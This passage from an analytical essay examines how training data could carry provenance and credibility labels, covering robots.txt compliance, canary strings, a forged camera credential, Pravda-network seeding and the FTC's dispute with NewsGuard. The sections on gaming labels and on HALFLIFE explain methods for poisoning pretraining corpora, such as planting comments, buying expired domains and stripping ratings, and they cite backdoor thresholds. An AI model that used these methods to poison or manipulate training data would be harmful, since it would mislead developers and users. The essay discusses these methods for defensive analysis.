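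With text, extraction does most of the damage, but no study seems to have measured what share of bylines and dates disappears this way.

Records also vanish when people merge finished datasets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers from MIT and elsewhere, audited more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for finetuning. Zewe reports in *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* that more than 70 percent lacked some licence information on the sites that hosted them, and about half had information that contained errors. The researchers then traced the datasets back to their makers and cut the share with unspecified licences to about 30 percent. The true licences were often stricter than the ones listed on the hosting sites.

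That is fairly encouraging, because much of the missing information could still be found. But people had to trace each dataset by hand, which would be impractical for the billions of pages in a crawl. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) concluded that no complete system for data provenance existed. Hohensinner and colleagues, who surveyed 95 publications, note that datasets can change after release while the earlier versions become inaccessible. They also note that when one model's output is used to train another, the first model's undisclosed sources add a second layer of unknown origin.

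### What labelling at scale would take

A crawl already records each page's web address. Once ratings exist, they are easy to apply, since the developer only has to look up each address in a table. The October 2026 Common Crawl has 2.16 billion pages, and Science Feedback's list covers 24,118 domains. The number of crawled pages with a rating depends on how many pages each rated domain contributes, which the example below assumes. The figures for signed text are also assumptions, and they are generous given the 0.54 percent for news images.

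| Label | Assumptions | Share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Every record keeps it | 100% |
| Site rating | 5,000 pages from each rated domain | 5.6% |
| Signature on text | 30% of pages are new enough, publishers sign 10% of those, and half of the signatures survive extraction | 1.5% |

If half of the signed pages are on rated sites, 6.3 percent of the crawl has a rating, a signature or both. The share with ratings depends heavily on the assumed number of pages per domain. Ratings cover 1.1 percent of the crawl at 1,000 pages per domain and 22 percent at 20,000. Signing new pages could cover at most 30 percent of the crawl, even if publishers signed all of them and every signature survived, because the other 70 percent is older. A publisher could sign its archive today, but that would show who vouches for the text now, without proving who wrote it or when.

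Labels can be useful even if they cover only a small share of the web, because raters concentrate on the news sites that people read most. But the labels leave out obscure blogs and aggregators that garble local stories, such as one about a town's water.

Rating every document by hand is impractical. Ai2 drew 3.15 billion web documents for Olmo 3, and rating them at five minutes each would take about 131,000 person-years. A small language model could do it for far less. FineWeb has up to 15 trillion tokens, so at an assumed 5 cents per million tokens, one pass would cost about $750,000. A large developer could easily afford that, but the ratings would be a model's opinions, so using them to train another model would be circular.

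### Whether developers honour the labels they can read

Permission labels are the best available test because websites have adopted them widely and outsiders can check some of the results. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), from Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, covers 11,100 popular landing pages. Robots.txt files disallow AI crawlers by name for 12.7 percent of these pages and disallow all bots for another 27.2 percent.

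Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a controlled experiment on one busy university website. They used four versions of the file for two weeks each, from almost no restrictions to a ban on every page for most bots. Under the ban, a bot could request only robots.txt itself, so its compliance was the share of its requests that went to that file:

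| Crawler | Operator | Promised to comply | Compliance with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 3% |

A rule that left a single folder open had mixed results. ClaudeBot stayed inside the folder, but only about 30 percent of GPTBot's requests complied. PerplexityBot and Applebot complied more often than under the ban, at 90 and 44 percent. Across all categories of bot, average compliance was 31 percent with this rule and 26 percent with the ban. The experiment also identified bots by the names they gave. An impostor that broke the rule under a well-known name would lower the real crawler's compliance figure, and a scraper posing as an ordinary browser wouldn't be counted against its operator.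 Even if a crawler obeys robots.txt, a text can still end up in training data because, as Balan and colleagues point out, the rule applies to the site and doesn't cover copies elsewhere.

TollBit, a company that sells controls on bots, reports worse figures. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26 percent of requests by AI bots bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier rate. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports the European figure for the first half of 2026. Page fetchers load pages in response to a user's question and don't collect training data. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to its fetcher, whereas Anthropic promises that all of its bots obey the file. The European figure is therefore weak evidence about training crawlers, and the 2025 figure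 combines different kinds of bot.

Obeying these labels also affects the credibility of the collected data, because reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates highly with sites that it considers sources of misinformation. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60 percent of the reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler in 2025, up from 23 percent in September 2023. The 2025 figure for misinformation sites was 9.1 percent.

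The researchers found 3,299 working reputable sites and 672 working misinformation sites, so misinformation sites made up 17 percent of the total. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 40 to 50 percent or more of the reputable ones refused major AI crawlers, compared with fewer than 5 percent of the misinformation ones. If those rates were 45 and 5 percent, a crawler that obeyed the refusals could visit about 1,868 reputable sites and 647 misinformation sites, and the misinformation share would rise to 26 percent. This rough calculation counts sites rather than pages and ignores older crawls and paid licences. Still, it gives developers who respect permission labels an added reason to use credibility labels, because weighting sites by credibility could restore some of the balance.

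Canary strings test whether developers respect a label inside the text. A canary string is a long random code that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, has one in every task. The code is too long to guess, so a model that can reproduce it without searching the web must have seen it in training.

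*Reasons to care about canary strings* lists several models, all released before 2026, that can reproduce a canary string meant to keep benchmark data out of training: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This shows that some pages with the string entered the training data, but they weren't necessarily benchmark pages, because the string also appears in blog posts about testing AI. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, therefore went too far in treating Gemini's ability as a sign that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company chooses not to filter on canary strings and instead searches for the benchmark questions themselves. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argued that this method is stronger because it also catches copies without the string, but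 would have preferred to use both.

Anthropic's public statements often imply that it filters out training data containing canary strings. It also has its own reason to want the strings to work. Simon Willison describes how a version of Claude absorbed details from a published paper on deceptive behaviour in an earlier model, after which Anthropic began putting canary strings in the transcripts it releases. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 could recite the BIG-bench canary string. The cause isn't public, but a label can evidently fail even at a company with good reason to filter on it.

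Developers may have more reason to use credibility labels, which could improve their products, than permission labels, which mostly take data away from them. But keeping test questions out of training also serves developers, and Google still preferred its own method to the label that outsiders supplied. Developers seem likely to do the same with credibility by training their own classifiers, as Ai2 did for quality, instead of relying on a rating organisation. It would also be harder to check whether they used credibility labels. A website's owner can see in the server logs whether a crawler obeyed a permission label, and anyone can ask a model for a canary string, but neither test would show whether a developer had given a low-rated page less weight.

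## How labels can be gamed

Once labels influence training, a manipulator can forge a label, remove an unfavourable one, earn a good one and then abuse it, or borrow someone else's. Cryptography helps only against forgery, and only if the signing device can be trusted.

### Forged credentials

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs with Content Credentials. About a week later, it confirmed a flaw. The photographer Adam Horshack had got the camera to sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate, and he later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that he exploited one of the camera's shooting modes. The cryptography was intact, but the camera put a genuine signature on a false record.

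Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, so genuine photographs from those weeks lost their credentials along with the forged picture of the pug. The common checking tools still accepted the forgeries, because by default they didn't check for revoked certificates. When Horshack turned that check on, the tools rejected his images. A developer who had screened pictures with the default settings would have labeled the pug picture as an original photograph.

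Revoking a certificate can protect later models if the developer recorded which certificate covered each file and checks again before each training run. It does not change a model that has already learned from the file, and further training on corrections may repair that model only partly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8 percent of the time. When Tian and Rizoiu used the models' yes-or-no answers to choose a capital from eight cards, the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Later training on true statements restored the direct answers but not the card choices. A developer who tested the repair only with direct questions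 could easily conclude too early that it had worked.

### Stripped labels

Removing an unfavourable label is easier than forging a favourable one. Copying or rewriting the text is often enough to remove it, and a missing credential raises little suspicion because so little content has one.

Credibility ratings apply to domains, so the owner of a low-rated site can easily escape its rating by publishing the same articles on a new, unrated domain. If a developer gives low-rated pages a quarter of the normal weight and unrated pages full weight, republishing quadruples the articles' weight.

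When the Latvian company Tilde built a model for 34 European languages, it used blocklists of domains linked to Russian propaganda but still found propaganda in the remaining text (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5 percent of the Russian total. Because the filter went by subject, it must have removed some accurate history and reporting too.

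### The Pravda network and chatbots that search

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes an enormous volume of articles on new domains. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts about 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages since June 2023, with around 18,000 more each day. The network only republishes material from Telegram channels and Russian state media. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) points out that this may get around restrictions on sanctioned outlets such as RT. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, and the EU sanctioned TigerWeb, the company linked to it, in July 2025. The network still published 5.2 million articles in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 6.8 million in all of 2025.

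In March 2025, NewsGuard published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which reported how ten leading chatbots responded to false claims spread by the Pravda network. According to Gizmodo's *Russia Is ‘Grooming’ Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*, the chatbots repeated the claims in about 34 percent of answers, debunked them in 48 percent and gave a non-response in 18 percent. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources.

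Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions and had relied on obscure ones. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two cities, collecting 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported the false claims. Another 8 percent cited Pravda sites, mostly without endorsing them, and nearly all of those citations came in reply to narrow questions that the mainstream press hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the cause was "data voids", or gaps in reliable coverage, and found little sign of successful manipulation.

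Alyukov and colleagues' figures are a useful corrective, though they come from only 13 questions and the rate for one chatbot, Gemini, was 13.5 percent. Their conclusion is less convincing because it assumes that successful seeding would produce Pravda citations on all kinds of questions. A manipulator gains much more by being the only source on an obscure event than by competing with the world's press over a famous one. A flood of articles may therefore work by filling gaps in coverage, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create such a gap artificially.

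Leaked documents also provide some evidence of intent. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 of them from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian firm. The documents include plans to influence search engines and chatbots with Wikipedia-style reference sites and about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. At least three of the Wikipedia-style sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. Such plans don't show that the efforts succeeded, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Russian propagandists often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

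Later tests used different questions, so they can't show a trend. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda domains but repeated Russian falsehoods from other unreliable sites. *Дослідження* (InternetUA, 2026) describes a study by the British think tank Demos, which examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by another sanctioned Russian outlet. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31 percent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 percent rebutted them.

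The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) assesses the disinformation risk of news sites. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested claims in about 70 percent of answers. But GDI deliberately chose claims without mainstream coverage, and "repeated" includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented a claim as true in about 20 percent of all its answers and Mistral in about 34 percent. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it hadn't, Mistral gave answers ranging from "no evidence" to "yes". Chatbots did far better on the fact-checked stories in NPR's test, so the availability of reliable coverage probably explains much of the difference.

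### Propaganda in training data

These tests show little about training, because the chatbots could search the web. *LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) uses the term in its title narrowly to mean the contamination of training data, and more broadly to include attacks through retrieval. A company can block a domain from its chatbot's search results within hours, but that doesn't remove the domain's influence from a model already trained on it.

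Pravda articles have reached the raw material for training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, found roughly 40,000 English-language ones in Common Crawl by November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier. DFRLab couldn't find a suitable open model recent enough to have learned from them, so it tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data end in December 2023, on older propaganda. Given the first sentence of an RT article about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. It also reproduced a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster, but it couldn't reproduce text from a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

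DFRLab takes this failure as a sign that archived text doesn't always reach a model. That is true of crawls in general, but this test is weak evidence for it, because Llama may have trained on the Doppelgänger pages without memorising them. Models mostly memorise passages that recur, and the crawler had archived the RT article at least 17 times. Even when a model can recite an article, that doesn't show that it treats the article's claims as true. Another operation, Glassbridge, spreads Chinese state media under new names, but the archive lacks the text of its pages because they load it with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.

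*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, the *Nature* study that NPR cited, provides evidence that mass-produced text can change a model's answers through training. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched an open training corpus for phrases from media that the Chinese state coordinates. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, and in up to 24 percent of those that mention political leaders or institutions. They then gave Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of its Chinese answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The extra training was concentrated, whereas other text would dilute these documents in ordinary pretraining. The phrase matching also matters for labels, because a rating of the original outlet would miss the same text on other sites.

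When reputable publishers opt out of crawling, they can unintentionally increase the share of government-controlled outlets in training data. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched pages in the FineWeb corpora with a database of state-owned and public media. In English, outlets under government control supplied 39 percent of these pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to independent outlets that opted out of crawling. State and public media together supplied 0.19 percent of all English pages in 2025, but 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian ones. In such languages, a manipulator would need far fewer articles to dominate a subject than in English.

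### Labels that someone earned and then abused

Search engines faced the same kinds of manipulation long before language models did. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, treated each link to a page as a vote for it. People responded by building networks of sites that linked to one another and by paying reputable sites for links. They also bought expired domains, which came with the links their previous owners had earned. Google did not add a specific rule against abusing expired domains to its spam policies until March 2024, about 25 years after it introduced PageRank.

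*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that buying expired domains can affect training data. Some datasets consist of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. Credibility ratings have a similar weakness, because a newspaper's new owner can keep its name and rating while changing what it prints.

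Adding a date to each rating would help, because a corpus can contain pages from before and after such a change. The date can matter a lot even when nobody is cheating. In 2025, the database that Li and colleagues used reclassified the parent agency of Voice of America from independent to controlled. They applied the 2025 labels to every year, so this one decision changed the label on most of their 15.7 million English pages from American outlets, including pages from years when the database had rated the agency independent.

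Search engines have an advantage over model developers because they can demote a site as soon as they catch it gaming the rankings. Developers have the advantage that attackers get slower and less certain feedback. A search spammer can check the rankings every morning and adjust, whereas someone who plants text for training may wait months for the next model and still not know whether the text got in.

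### Borrowed labels and HALFLIFE

Anyone who can add text to a reputable page can use its label without earning one. Graf and colleagues studied the public comment areas under articles and blog posts. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a planted comment reaches a training corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

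They scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4 percent. To avoid harming real websites, they inserted the planted text into archived copies, in place of existing comments. Resiliparse, the extraction program, kept 71.9 percent of it. Ai2's filters for Olmo 3 then let through 5.5 percent of the pages: 28.8 percent passed the general rules, 40.4 percent of those passed the language filters, and 47.1 percent of the remainder passed the quality filter. The result is

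0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

The filters did little to remove the planted text. Pages with ordinary comments survived filtering 7.2 percent of the time, which Graf and colleagues don't consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted text. But advertisements are a poor way to get text into training data, because the HTML that the crawler saves usually doesn't include their text.

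Graf and colleagues note that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Ai2's corpus, which is 0.067 percent of documents. That comparison assumes a manipulator who comments on every page that has comments. Earlier research found that 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase. Graf and colleagues calculate that, at a rate of 0.13 percent, someone would have to attempt about 190,000 pages to place that many documents, which they consider feasible with automation.

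Changing what a model prefers or believes could take much more text than planting a backdoor. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When this text made up 0.001 percent of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the promoted brand 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent without it. After finetuning on ordinary conversations, the difference shrank to 2.3 percentage points. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.001 percent is 59 million tokens, or more than a million comments of the length they used. To get that many through, a manipulator would have to attempt roughly 900 million pages. Far fewer would be enough if the number of documents matters more than their share of the corpus, as it does for backdoors, but the experiment doesn't show which applies to preferences.

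Credibility labels could make planted comments more effective. If a developer doubles the weight of text from a highly rated newspaper's site, a comment planted under one of its articles also gets double weight. With metadata conditioning, the model would learn to predict the comment after seeing the newspaper's web address. To prevent this, developers would have to label individual passages rather than whole pages, because the comment and the article share a page.

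Someone can also give a false claim Wikipedia's label by adding it to an article there. In March 2025, CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia. These are a tiny share of Wikipedia's references, and volunteers can remove them. But some developers repeat Wikipedia several times in their training data, so a false sentence that survives there has more weight in training than it would on a Pravda site.

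### Defences and their weaknesses

Labelling the parts of a page separately is the most direct answer to borrowing. In 2005, search engines introduced a tag that lets a website mark links it doesn't vouch for, and in 2019 Google added one specifically for links in users' posts. Extraction programs could similarly separate comments from articles, as Graf and colleagues suggest. This depends on recognising the comment area, and it doesn't cover a press release that an editor has pasted into an article. Dropping all comments would remove many useful explanations. As an alternative, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to any page with an open comment form, but this would penalise a newspaper for what its readers might write.

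They also propose comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating new user-submitted text as higher risk. This could catch a comment added years after an article appeared, but not text already there on the crawler's first visit. Active discussion pages would produce constant false alarms.

A retrieval system can quickly revoke a site's good standing, but GDI's results suggest that this may achieve little by itself. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The claims had presumably spread to sites that weren't on the list, as NewsGuard had found in May 2025.

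Checking claims across independent sources addresses copying more directly, provided the developer can recognise reworded copies. But it can't settle a claim that has only one source. Many propaganda stories have only one source, but so does an honest scoop, such as the regional newspaper's report of lead in the tap water on the morning it was published.

Random audits make it riskier to abuse an earned label. If a share f of a site's pages is false, an auditor who checks k random pages will find at least one with probability

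1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If one page in a hundred on a site is false, checking 300 pages gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false page, and takes 25 hours at five minutes per page. Rare planted text is much harder to find. If 250 planted pages were hidden among the 3.15 billion web documents that Ai2 drew for Olmo 3, auditors would have to read about 8.7 million pages for an even chance of finding one. That would take roughly 360 person-years, and the auditor who reached the page would still have to notice that it was false.

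## Disputes over who decides what counts as credible

Audits and revocations protect a label from gaming, but someone has to decide that a page is false or that a site has lost its good standing. When a browser extension shows a rating, readers can look up the reasons for it and ignore it if they disagree. They can't do either when a developer has used the rating to train a model. If a few developers weighted their data by the same rating, the rater's judgements would affect the answers given to a very large number of people, few of whom could tell.

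Suppose a rater wrongly fails a regional newspaper for publishing false content, so three developers halve the weight of its articles in their training data. People who ask a chatbot about their town's water don't see the rating. The newspaper can't trace any lost traffic to the rating, so it may never complain. If it does complain and wins a correction, the correction won't affect models already in use, only new ones the developers train.

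Raters, developers and governments would each have some power over what counts as credible. A rater writes the criteria and decides which sites pass, but it can't affect a model unless a developer adopts its ratings. The developer chooses the rater, sets how much a score counts and decides what happens to unrated sites. A government can require a label, investigate a rater or restrict who may use its ratings. Developers currently have most of the control over training data, and none of the leading ones has confirmed training on an outside rater's scores. Fears about raters are therefore mostly about what they could do in the future, but the US government has already used its powers against a rater.

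### The FTC and NewsGuard

On 20 May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The FTC asked for records going back to 2018, including the company's methods, journalistic materials and communications. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

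The investigation was about advertising, not AI. NewsGuard also sells its ratings to advertising agencies, which use them to avoid placing ads on sites that might embarrass their clients. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman since January 2025, suspected that agencies and advertisers had agreed to withhold advertising from certain publishers. An agency can normally decide on its own to avoid a website, but an agreement between competitors to boycott it may break antitrust law. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson points out that NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients of such demands, and argues that the FTC therefore hadn't singled it out for its speech.

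But Ferguson had taken sides before the investigation began. In November 2024, he wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts", possibly illegally, to censor conservative and independent media. The same month, Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, accused the company of belonging to a "censorship cartel".

In September 2025, the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic, which created the world's largest advertising company. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) objects to a condition in the order that keeps the merged company from relying on ratings that reflect "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". The condition wasn't in the order's first draft. *A First Amendment Win*, from the free-market think tank R Street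 Institute, says the FTC added it after Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, filed a comment asking for the order to cover NewsGuard.

NewsGuard sued on 6 February 2026, arguing that the demand and the merger condition violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. It had already told the FTC that its legal costs exceeded 28 percent of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. Ferguson replied that every such demand costs money and that this one hadn't chilled NewsGuard's speech, because NewsGuard had kept publishing as before.

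In April 2026, the FTC settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, on terms it called "materially identical" to Omnicom's. It then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, telling the court that the settlements had resolved the matter. The agencies may still follow ratings like NewsGuard's if an advertiser explicitly asks them to. According to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*, NewsGuard decided to continue its challenge to the Omnicom condition.

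Judge Dabney Friedrich refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it hadn't shown irreparable harm, though she left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed, and in May Perlman (2026) reported in *NewsGuard Wants Appeal Over FTC 'Retaliation' Fast-Tracked* that the company had asked the appeals court to hurry. In early October, the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what kind of harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. They don't appear to have ruled by early December.

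The remaining conditions probably hurt NewsGuard more than the withdrawn demand did, because they affect its customers. They are also hard to explain as a remedy for collusion, since they restrict even an advertising agency that adopts a rating on its own. In a related case in August 2025, another judge found retaliation and blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog. The FTC appealed.

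None of these conditions binds AI developers, but the FTC's antitrust theory could apply to them if several agreed to exclude the same low-rated sites. A developer that licensed a rating independently would face less legal risk. The antitrust risk is a problem for anyone who wants a common industry standard, under which publishers would have to satisfy only one set of rules.

### China Daily and Newsmax

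Conservative critics say that NewsGuard's criteria leave room for political bias, and that training on its scores would build the bias into a chatbot where nobody can see it. In June 2026, the Washington Free Beacon supported this argument by comparing NewsGuard's scores for Chinese state media with those for conservative American outlets. *China Daily*, which the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department runs, scored more than twice as high as Newsmax. Most of the difference comes from a single criterion, worth 22 points, on whether a site publishes much false or seriously misleading content:

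| Outlet | NewsGuard score | Points for avoiding false content | Points from the other eight criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| *China Daily* | 44.5 | 22 | 22.5 |
| One America News | 22.5 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Newsmax | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| *The Federalist* | 17.5 | 0 | 17.5 |

NewsGuard's Matt Skibinski called the comparison cherry-picked. He said that Fox News and the *New York Post* score well above *China Daily*, and that Newsmax did badly because it had published enough false claims to fail the criterion. *China Daily* had also published false claims, but not often enough to fail it. NewsGuard also tells readers to "proceed with caution" on *China Daily*, and all four sites fall below the 60 points it requires to consider a site reliable. A developer who dropped every site below 60 would exclude all four, while one who weighted pages in proportion to the score would count a page from *China Daily*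 2.2 times as much as one from Newsmax.

A more serious problem, which Skibinski conceded, is that a government can protect its own media's score by suppressing evidence, because NewsGuard calls a claim false only if clear evidence contradicts it. He considers this rule better than guessing, and he is probably right for a rater who has to justify each mark to the publisher. But the rule gives the most repressive governments the greatest advantage. Marking outlets down for state control, in addition to applying the nine criteria, would help, though raters would also have to judge which public broadcasters are independent.

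Gene Hamilton, president of the conservative group America First Legal, would prefer that NewsGuard not rate Chinese outlets. Leaving *China Daily* unrated may be more honest with human readers than giving it a score of 44.5. But it could backfire in AI training, because a developer who gave unrated sites full weight would then give *China Daily* more weight than before.

The evidence that NewsGuard has a general bias against conservatives is mixed. The Washington Free Beacon counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who had donated to Democrats between 2015 and 2022, and six who had donated to Republicans. It also cites several studies in which left-leaning outlets scored higher on average. Donations don't show how an analyst rated a particular site, and an average gap doesn't establish bias, since the outlets may differ in how often they publish false claims. In its answer to Carr, NewsGuard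 (2024) pointed out that Fox News outscored MSNBC and the conservative *Washington Examiner* outscored the *New York Times*, but a few such pairs can't show whether the ratings are biased overall.

The Free Beacon found an apparent error in NewsGuard's entry on it. NewsGuard had accused the site of publishing a false claim about a voter registration tool in medical software. The Free Beacon's reporter produced two web pages that supported the claim, and NewsGuard removed the accusation without admitting a mistake. The accusation hadn't affected the site's score, but the case shows that a dispute over one sentence can depend on documents that a rater covering thousands of sites may not have seen.

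### The draft policy on AI accuracy

In July 2026, the FTC turned to AI developers with a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which interprets the existing law against deceiving consumers. The FTC argues that people reasonably expect a chatbot to aim for truthful answers, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards ideological goals may be deceiving them. This would apply even if the company was trying to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's AI law. Both FTC commissioners voted to publish the draft, and the public could comment until 31 July. The FTC doesn't seem to have adopted a final version.

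The draft is about outputs and doesn't mention a list of approved sources, but a developer who used credibility ratings in training would be changing outputs on purpose. If the aim was accuracy, the ratings would seem to serve the expectation that the FTC describes. But Ferguson regards NewsGuard's ratings as a tool for suppressing conservative speech, so he might well see the same practice as ideological. Another chairman could apply the same text to a developer who gave extra weight to conservative outlets.

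According to the draft, as quoted in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), a company may be able to avoid deception by disclosing its aims truthfully, provided it makes clear that it prioritizes objectives other than those users expect. More disclosure would help with the worry about hidden influence. However, the condition is strange for credibility ratings, because a developer who believed the ratings made answers more accurate would have to present them as a departure from what users want.

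Most of the published objections concern the FTC's role as judge. Techdirt, a technology blog that strongly opposes the draft, argues that the FTC offers no evidence of what consumers expect. It also cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that government may not "un-bias" private expression. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that some state AI laws threaten free speech but urges the agency to use its own authority with restraint.

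EFF (2026), a digital rights group that commented jointly with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, points out that a language model is accurate in the strict sense when it matches the probabilities in its training text, even if those probabilities don't match the truth. A policy that treated the unweighted web as neutral would therefore protect whichever claim appeared most often. The draft doesn't explicitly treat the unweighted web as neutral, but its distinction between natural and steered output suggests that view.

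### China's rule on training sources

China regulates the sources directly. In February 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published basic security requirements for generative AI services. Developers must assess each source before collecting text from it and check again afterward. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal or unhealthy" information, they must not collect from the source or, after collection, train on it. A national standard based on these requirements, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and appears to keep the threshold. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies need the authorities' approval to offer many chatbots to the public, and the authorities use such requirements to judge them.

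The prohibited categories come from China's rules on online content. They include pornography, incitement to violence, rumours that disturb public order, and content that opposes the basic principles of the constitution or harms the nation's honour and interests. Some of these categories apply whether or not a statement is true, so an accurate article about the repression of Uyghurs could count against its publisher, while a false one that praises the government might not.

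Under the threshold, developers also have to judge whole sources. If a foreign newspaper has 10,000 articles in Chinese and 600 of them fall into a prohibited category, the share is 6 percent and the developer has to leave out the other 9,400 as well. If only 400 do, the source passes and the developer filters the articles individually. A newspaper could therefore get into Chinese training data by reporting less on prohibited subjects. Few foreign newspapers would do so for that reason alone, but any source rating creates an incentive to meet its criteria, and in this case a government chooses them.

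Excluding critical sources also raises the share of everything else. Waight, Yang and colleagues found that state-coordinated text made up as much as 24 percent of the Chinese documents about some political subjects in an open corpus. If another 30 percent were critical reports and a developer removed them, the state's share would rise to 34 percent. State-coordinated text can greatly change a model's answers. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers' model originally called China an autocracy but described it as democratic after further training on 64,000 state-scripted examples.

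Western developers don't have to follow China's rule, but they collect text that Chinese censorship has shaped. Lin and Blachez (2026), in an audit for NewsGuard, tested 11 AI tools on ten false claims that favoured China. The tools repeated the claims in 33 percent of Mandarin answers and 24 percent of English answers. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the media available in each language. Ten claims are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the larger academic study found a difference in the same direction.

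The FTC's draft would leave developers free to choose their sources, and American companies can challenge the agency in court, as NewsGuard has. China, by contrast, tells developers which sources to leave out, on grounds that include loyalty to the state. Both measures show that once developers use a label in training, a government may want to control it.

### Publishers without a label

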